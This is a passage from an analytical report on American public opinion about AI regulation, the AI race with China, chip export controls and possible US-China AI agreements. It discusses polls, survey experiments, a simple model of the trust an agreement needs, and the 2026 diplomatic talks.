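2. **Risks of an arms race.** The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted Elon Musk.
3. **Common humanity.** The race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The article quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

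Respondents then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if this meant giving up some U.S. advantages.

On average, people agreed weakly with both more military AI and cooperation. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so support for one barely predicted support for the other. As in the 2026 polls, many people did not see a choice between competing with China and reducing the danger.

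The call to stay ahead of China had no clear effect on agreement with military investment or with cooperation. Only the article on the risks of an arms race had a clear effect, lowering average agreement with military investment by 27%. Those who read it also agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment. The 27% is the drop in average agreement, on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, not the share of people who changed sides.

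The third article oddly had no clear effect, though it gave the same warning about war. Readers may have found Musk more convincing than Hawking in 2018, or the appeal to common humanity may have distracted them from the danger. Chance is also a possible explanation. Three articles and two statements make six comparisons, and even if none of the articles had any effect, the probability of at least one significant result would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶, assuming independence). An effect this large is less likely to be a fluke than one that is barely significant, but it would be more convincing if somebody had replicated it.

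The experiment is also a limited test of the race argument, because even the comparison group had read that an arms race with China was beginning. Zhang and Dafoe therefore measured the effect of an extra call to win on people who already had a race in mind, while America's New Majority Project measured the effect of mentioning China for the first time. Both results could be right if the first mention changes people's opinions and further urging does little. In that case, much of the effect would already have been present in polls by 2026, since politicians had been talking about the AI race for years.

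Military AI is also a special case, because a person could want the army to have better drones and still want strict tests for chatbots. Neither of the two statements mentioned safety rules for American companies, except as standards that both countries might adopt together.

### Does a Chinese threat unite the parties?

Seeing China as a common enemy might help Congress agree on AI, or it might give the parties another issue to fight over. In a 2019 experiment by the political scientist Rachel Myrick, warnings about China from the Trump administration seemed to push Democrats and Republicans further apart.

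Another team tested this again in September 2023, with 3,335 people who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. A comparison group read nothing. Each of the other groups read a warning from the Biden administration, the Trump administration or nonpartisan experts that China was building a world-class military, stealing information and using subsidies to give its companies an advantage.

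The researchers then asked about four policies: higher military spending, less scientific exchange with China, less trade with China, and financial support for American companies in strategic industries. The warning raised support in all 24 estimates, one for each combination of three messengers, two parties and four policies. Republicans became tougher on China even when the warning came from Biden, and Democrats did even when it came from Trump. The gap between the parties did not significantly widen on any policy.

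The warning shifted opinion in both parties in the same direction, but respondents did not like the other party any better afterwards on any of four measures. The researchers think the warning worked across party lines because, by 2023, Democrats and Republicans already largely agreed that China was a threat, so most of them would find it believable whoever gave it.

This may not carry over to AI rules, on which the parties' leaders disagree. Trump has cited China as a reason not to slow down, and a Democrat might reject that argument because it comes from him. All four policies in the experiment also have the government doing more, by spending, restricting or subsidising, whereas people who make the race argument usually want it to do less. A voter alarmed about China could reasonably want Washington both to fund American AI and to regulate it.

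### Has opinion reached policy?

Congress has acted partly in line with public opinion. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll a year later, only 16% of voters, and 20% of Republicans, wanted to bar states from regulating AI.

The Senate vote is weaker evidence of public influence than it looks. State attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors had lobbied against the ban, largely to protect their own states' laws. Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise fell apart, so the final count overstates the opposition.

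Voters also don't object to federal control as such. The AI Policy Institute points out that 70% want states to keep some authority, including 50% who would let them use it only until Congress passes its own rules. Adding that 50% to the 16% who would bar states immediately gives a 66% majority that could accept a single national law. Voters mostly reject taking power from the states without federal rules to replace theirs. Trump issued his December 2025 order against state AI laws before Congress had passed a national law.

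The president has also preferred voluntary measures. Shortly before Quinnipiac published its poll, he and about twenty technology executives agreed on steps that included independent evaluations of AI models but no new binding federal rules, El Balad reports. Independent evaluation is popular, but voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

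Politicians can ignore such majorities because few people choose candidates based on AI. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But when the magazine The Argument asked 3,008 registered voters for their two most important issues a few days later, just 6% named AI. Voters can call many issues urgent, but naming AI among their top two means leaving out something else, such as prices or health care.

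Even voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely rank it as a top issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of The Argument's respondents thought extinction was likely, and that 25% of the whole sample thought so but did not rank AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who did both, or about 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% among voters in general. The others may doubt that any politician can prevent extinction, or may have given an answer they don't act on.

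Voters who care about AI had no obvious party to support before the November 2026 midterms. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better.

A small group can still matter in a close race. If 6% of voters care a great deal about AI and a fifth of them switch from one candidate to the other because of it, 1.2% of the electorate changes sides. Each switch subtracts a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other, so the margin moves by 2.4 points. For a politician, the 6% may therefore be worth more attention than the 64% who tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, particularly if the 6% grows. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue.

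## Do people support chip controls and agreements with China?

Most Americans support barring China from buying the best AI chips, but far more want closer economic ties with China than want to cut them. These views are compatible, since a person can refuse to sell a rival something dangerous and still want to negotiate with it. Pollsters have asked about AI agreements much less often than about chips, so most evidence on agreements comes from experiments on related questions.

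### Who should get the chips?

In early May 2026, a week before President Trump flew to Beijing, the conservative think tank American Compass (2026) had YouGov ask 1,000 registered voters about export controls on AI chips.

| Group | Ban all AI chip sales to China | Sell only less advanced chips | Sell the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 58% | 33% | 9% |
| Democrats | 50% | 38% | 12% |
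| Independents | 55% | 35% | 10% |
| Republicans | 67% | 29% | 4% |
| Born 1997–2006 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Born 1981–1996 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Born 1965–1980 | 65% | 29% | 6% |
| Born 1946–1964 | 69% | 25% | 6% |

(The three smallest figures in the last column are what remains after the other two.)

Hardly anyone in any group wants to sell China the best chips. Opinions on selling older chips differ mainly between generations. The poll's youngest group had only 122 people, too few to tell whether more people that age prefer selling older chips or selling none.

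YouGov asked the question in two steps. It first gave one argument for selling AI chips to China and one against, and had people choose. It then described a compromise, selling chips a year or two behind the best, and gave arguments for and against that too. People who had chosen a ban could keep that answer or switch to the compromise. The 58% who stayed with a ban had therefore turned down a moderate alternative, which makes the figure more convincing than a simple yes-or-no result.

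The wording still slightly favored the ban. The question stated as fact that the United States is "far ahead of China" in AI chips, which suggests a lead worth protecting. Also, only the argument for a ban included a rebuttal, which was that China would never let an American company control its market. American Compass has a stake in the answer because it published a policy plan that calls for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China.

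The chip question had no "not sure" option, and many people probably are unsure. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) asked 1,068 adults later that month whether American companies should share AI research with Chinese ones, and 53% said no, 10% said yes and 36% did not know. More people (39%) favoured sharing medical research, so the objection seems to be specific to AI.

In June 2024, 63% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that exporting powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China should be illegal, and 14% disagreed, according to TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*. Some of the 63% may not have realised that a strict ban would also stop American companies from releasing powerful open-weight models at home, because a company cannot keep a published open-weight model out of China.

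### Reasons for a ban

American Compass asked the 909 people who wanted at least some restrictions which argument for them was the best:

| Best argument | People who would ban all sales | People who would sell older chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime | 44% | 26% |
| China takes American companies' technology, then pushes them out | 18% | 29% |
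| The United States is in a race and needs the biggest possible lead | 17% | 18% |
| None of these is a good argument | 21% | 27% |

The race argument was the least popular of the three in both groups. Only half of all respondents thought that winning the AI race was at least somewhat important, and a quarter said that AI is not a race because everyone benefits from progress. (The think tank's summary gives 54% for the first figure, but the numbers in its chart add up to 50%.) Support for chip controls therefore doesn't depend mainly on the race argument, and many people who reject the idea of a race would still keep the best chips from China.

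The most popular argument combines two ideas, that AI is dangerous and that China's government is authoritarian, so the poll results can't show how much each contributed to its support. This matters because people who mainly fear the technology might also welcome limits on American AI, while those more worried about the Chinese government might want American companies to move faster.

Even people with the toughest views on China mostly want to do business with it. American Compass classed 39% of respondents as "strong hawks", who saw China as a rival or adversary and opposed both Chinese investment in the United States and at least some chip sales. Of these hawks, 55% wanted Trump to seek a deal for more economic cooperation at the Beijing summit, and 24% wanted him to take a hard line that would separate the two economies further. Among all respondents, the figures were 66% and 12%. In another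 poll that month, by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, most Americans also wanted to keep a strong trading relationship with China, though they saw it as an economic rival seeking global dominance (Montanaro, 2026, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs, Iran*).

### Would Americans accept an AI agreement?

The closest thing to a recent poll on an AI treaty is CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of Maryland. It reports that majorities in both parties favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Such a ban is easy to support because many people find these weapons repellent and it would cost American companies little. The result doesn't show that Americans would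 accept a limit on how powerful their country's best AI models may become, even if China accepted the same limit.

Distrust is the obvious obstacle to agreements with China. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the CCP to comply with international agreements to limit AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Americans have since become somewhat friendlier to China, so the figure may be lower now, but it would have to fall a lot before most people trusted China to comply.

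The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that just 5% of Americans expect AI to have a positive impact on U.S.-China relations, the lowest figure for any subject it asked about. People who expect AI to make relations worse may want an agreement with China for that reason, so the finding is not evidence that the public opposes one.

The polls on slowing down AI mostly asked about the United States acting alone. Respondents who opposed a slowdown because China might take the lead would have less reason to oppose a limit on both countries. Support should therefore be higher for a joint slowdown than for a purely American one, as long as people believe China would comply.

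### National rules or international ones?

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, compared what people in seven countries want from AI rules. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025, 14,239 members of online panels in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, at least 2,000 in each country, saw pairs of proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in three ways:

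| Feature | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Each person judged nine pairs, three about AI at work, three about policing and three about warfare. The features were combined at random, so a feature that people chose more often must have appealed to them in its own right.

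The purpose of the rules affected choices most. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred international rules to national ones and government rules to company rules, but only by about 3 points each.

These gaps would be larger if the two proposals always had different versions of a feature. For any given feature, both proposals had the same version in about 43% of the pairs, so that feature could not affect the decision. In the other 57%, a 12-point average gap implies a gap of about 21 points (12/0.57), meaning people picked the safety proposal about 60% of the time. The same calculation gives about 53% for the international proposal, so people in these countries lean only slightly towards international rules.

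Preferences also differed by country. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa preferred international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national ones, most strongly for military AI, and Americans had no clear preference. The preference for international rules over national ones was therefore weakest in the two countries that would have to agree on limits for the most advanced AI.

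Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in leading countries see less to gain from rules that bind everyone, as happens with trade and the environment. That is plausible, but two countries are too few to establish it. China and the United States are also large, militarily powerful and proud of their independence, which could also explain the result. Chinese respondents were probably not just repeating their government's foreign policy, because Chinese officials regularly call for global cooperation on AI. They may trust their own government, or be reluctant to say otherwise.

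People preferred national rules but did not reject international ones. They also rated each proposal from 1 to 7, and across the seven countries even the less popular versions scored above the midpoint of 4. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than people elsewhere did. This may partly reflect a habit of giving high ratings, but such ratings would be surprising from a public strongly opposed to international rules.

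Americans and Chinese people also agreed more than their answers about the level of regulation suggest. Both preferred rules made by governments to rules made by companies. Americans clearly preferred safety to innovation, and Chinese respondents leaned the same way, though their result narrowly missed statistical significance. People in both countries liked the combination of safety, government authority and international rules fairly well.

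About 39% of respondents failed a demanding attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. The results were slightly stronger among those who passed, so careless answers probably hid some real preferences rather than creating false ones. A bigger limitation is that "international level" could mean a United Nations treaty, an agreement among allies or a deal between the United States and China. The experiment did not mention inspections, the risk of cheating or having China as a partner, and an American who likes the idea of global rules may dislike all three.

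### Does distrust of China go with support for military AI?

People who see a rival as a threat may want their own armed forces to have better AI and be less willing to accept limits. The survey behind *Beyond Killer Robots* can be used to test the first part of this idea. In January 2026, the survey asked 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries how appropriate six military uses of AI were and how far they trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly in the world.

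Trust in China had no clear link with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, even Taiwan and the United States. In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI, perhaps because of the war in Ukraine. But the link was weak: in Finland, support was only about 0.3 points higher on a 7-point scale among people with no trust in Russia than among those with complete trust (0.05 × 6).

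General attitudes made a much larger difference. A person at the top of the scale for believing that AI benefits society was about 2.7 points more supportive than an otherwise similar person at the bottom. The equivalent difference for hawkishness, the belief that military force is sometimes necessary and useful, was about 1 point. Hawkishness differs from feeling threatened, since a hawk may want strong armed forces even if no particular country seems dangerous.

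People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use. *Beyond Killer Robots* suggests that some of them may be following the logic of a security dilemma, in which the more powerful they think AI is, the more dangerous it seems to let only other countries have it. It is also possible that they simply think AI is important. Because the survey questioned each person only once, it cannot show which explanation is right, or whether any of these attitudes caused support for military AI.

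Overall, the results give little support to the idea that distrust of China makes people want military AI. They do not show how distrust affects support for an agreement, where the other side's honesty matters much more directly.

### Does it matter that China is not a democracy?

Most Americans know that China is not a democracy. In YouGov's May survey, 57% called its government authoritarian, 3% democratic and 15% a mix of the two. In the American Compass poll, 70% thought that because the CCP controls both private companies and the military, helping one can help the other.

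Experiments on war suggest that such beliefs affect how threatening a country seems. The political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks described an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons to people in Britain and the United States. Their 2013 article, *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, reports what happened when they told some people at random that the country was a democracy and others that it was not:

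| Support for a military strike | If the country is a democracy | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 21% | 34% |
| United States | 42% | 53% |

Calling the country a democracy lowered support for a strike by 13 points in Britain and 11 in the United States. People thought a democracy with nuclear weapons would be less of a threat, and they had more moral objections to attacking it. Whether the country was a democracy had little effect on how bad they expected the consequences of a strike to be or whether they thought it would work.

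The same two reactions could affect opinion on AI. An American who thinks an authoritarian government is more likely to misuse powerful AI has a reason to support chip controls and to worry more about losing a race. But the experiment measured support for bombing a country, and its results may not apply to treaties. Many respondents would not attack even a non-democracy, and some might want a treaty with a dangerous country more than with a harmless one; the United States, for example, had little need for a nuclear arms treaty with Britain.

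Tomz and Weeks later found in *Human Rights and Public Support for War* (2020) that people are also less willing to attack a country that respects human rights. If this holds for China, reports from Xinjiang or Hong Kong could influence how Americans see Chinese AI even when they have nothing to do with AI.

### Does it help to take the other side's view?

A common suggestion for reducing hostility is to have each side imagine how it looks to the other. Americans might then understand why Beijing sees chip controls as an attempt to keep China weak, and Chinese people might understand why China's secrecy and growing army worry Americans.

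In *Perspective-Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this with parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. In both countries they found the kind of thinking that drives a security dilemma, in which people fail to see how their own country's defensive steps look from outside. Considering the other side's perspective was much less helpful in reducing hostility than many international relations scholars had expected, and it could backfire when people felt that the other country threatened their identity or goals.

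Taking another person's perspective calms people when it shows that they had misjudged the other's intentions, but not when it confirms their fears. If an American believes that China wants to dominate Asia, thinking about the world from Beijing's point of view may only make that aim more vivid.

The experiments did not concern AI, and a short survey exercise differs from years of contact between officials or scientists. Still, the results give reason to doubt that goodwill campaigns would build much support for an AI agreement. An agreement that people could support without trusting the other side would be more promising.

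### How much trust does an agreement need?

A simple calculation shows how little trust might be enough. Suppose that both countries consider an agreement to limit the most dangerous AI development. Let *R* be the value to the United States if both sides keep to it, *D* the value of a race, and *S* the value if the United States keeps to it while China cheats. If the chance that China complies is *p*, the agreement is worth *pR* + (1 − *p*)*S* on average. That is better than a race when:

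*p* > (*D* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*)

With *R* = 10, *D* = 4 and *S* = 0, the agreement is worth signing if the chance of compliance is above 40%. Verification, meaning ways for each country to check on the other, could reduce the harm to the United States from being cheated, by letting it discover cheating early and start racing again. If this raises *S* from 0 to 3, the chance of compliance only has to be above 1/7, or about 14%.

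Someone who thinks China has a 30% chance of complying would probably tell a pollster that they don't trust China. With these values, they should reject an agreement without verification but accept one with it. The 74% who distrusted the CCP in 2024 might include many people who would support a deal with good inspections. The poll did not include a question about inspections, so it can't show how many.

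The values also depend on what a person fears. Someone who thinks a race would probably end with AI escaping human control might set *D* at 1, and would then need only a 10% chance of compliance, even without verification. Someone who thinks China would impose permanent tyranny if it cheated might set *S* at −20, and would need an 80% chance. Beliefs about the Chinese government can therefore affect support for an agreement by changing both how likely cheating seems and how bad its results seem.

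The biggest omission is the United States' own temptation to cheat. The formula treats racing as equally valuable whatever China does, but a country may gain more by racing while its rival holds back. Call the value of doing so *T*. The agreement is then better only when:

*p* > (*D* − *S*)/[(*D* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)]

Keeping *R* at 10 and *D* at 4 gives these results:

| Situation | *S* | *T* | Chance of compliance needed |
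|---|---|---|---|
| No verification, nothing to gain by cheating | 0 | 4 | 40% |
| No verification, much to gain by cheating | 0 | 8 | 67% |
| Verification of China only | 3 | 8 | 33% |
| Verification of both countries | 3 | 5 | 17% |

In the last row, inspectors would also catch American cheating, so the United States would gain less from cheating. Accepting inspections can therefore make a country's promise easier to keep, and so easier for the other side to believe. As in the earlier model of restraint and racing, no amount of trust is enough if *T* is greater than *R*.

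China's leaders have to make the same calculation about the United States, and both countries have to accept the result. China's leaders have reason to doubt the United States, because it withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying.

The model also represents verification as something a country either has or lacks. Real inspectors miss some cheating, sometimes raise false alarms, and may learn secrets the host wants to protect. They could count the chips in a large data centre, but they would find it much harder to detect a better training method or a small hidden project. On the other hand, the model leaves out the fact that a government is less likely to cheat if it expects to get caught.

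Two agreements with the Soviet Union show that inspections can make a difference. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but continued the secret weapons programme that caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, each country stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Senate approved that treaty by 93 votes to 5, although probably few senators trusted the Soviet government. The Soviet Union destroyed the missiles the treaty covered, though these were much easier to count than AI models.

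### What the two governments agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second round never took place because the new Trump administration let the talks lapse, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

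At the Beijing summit of May 13–15, 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who represents the United States on the subject, said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. Both governments can easily support this because it does not limit what either may build.

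During the summit, Reuters reported that the American government had approved sales of up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to each of about ten Chinese companies. The H200 is not Nvidia's best chip, so the decision was close to the compromise that 33% of voters had chosen in the American Compass poll two weeks earlier. In the same poll, 58% wanted no sales. The United States required a share of the revenue and insisted that the chips pass through American territory for testing, which made China suspect tampering. Fudan University notes that Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips by late May.

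Officials from the two countries discussed AI again during trade talks in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports the same two results. The only obvious difference is that the White House said both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of AI, while Xinhua kept writing "artificial intelligence".

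In November, Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that military uses of AI should involve humans, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

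It is not clear what this commits them to. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that picked its own target in a small skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a person had made a decision or just approved a machine's recommendation.

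People in both countries would probably approve of the principle. *Beyond Killer Robots* covered nine countries, including China and the United States, and in all of them people considered a system that kills without human intervention the least appropriate of the six military uses. But an informal understanding between two leaders is much weaker than the treaty that majorities of Republicans and Democrats supported in CISSM's survey.

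After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Yet at the summit in Shenzhen he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The two remarks are consistent if he means that each country should make similar rules for itself. That would suit Chinese respondents in the seven-country experiment, who preferred national rules, and would probably not bother most Americans, who had no clear preference.

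The American government tightened its chip controls while it was holding talks with China. The Straits Times reports that on November 16, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department further limited China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. American voters say they want roughly this combination of talks and tighter controls.

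The 2026 agreements need very little trust. If China failed to report an AI incident through the new channel, the United States would be hardly worse off than with no channel. In the simple version of the model, a deal with *R* = 5, *D* = 4 and *S* = 3.9 is worth making if the chance of compliance is above about 9%. A limit on the most powerful AI would need far more trust, or inspections in its place. By the end of November, the two governments had announced neither such a limit nor inspections.
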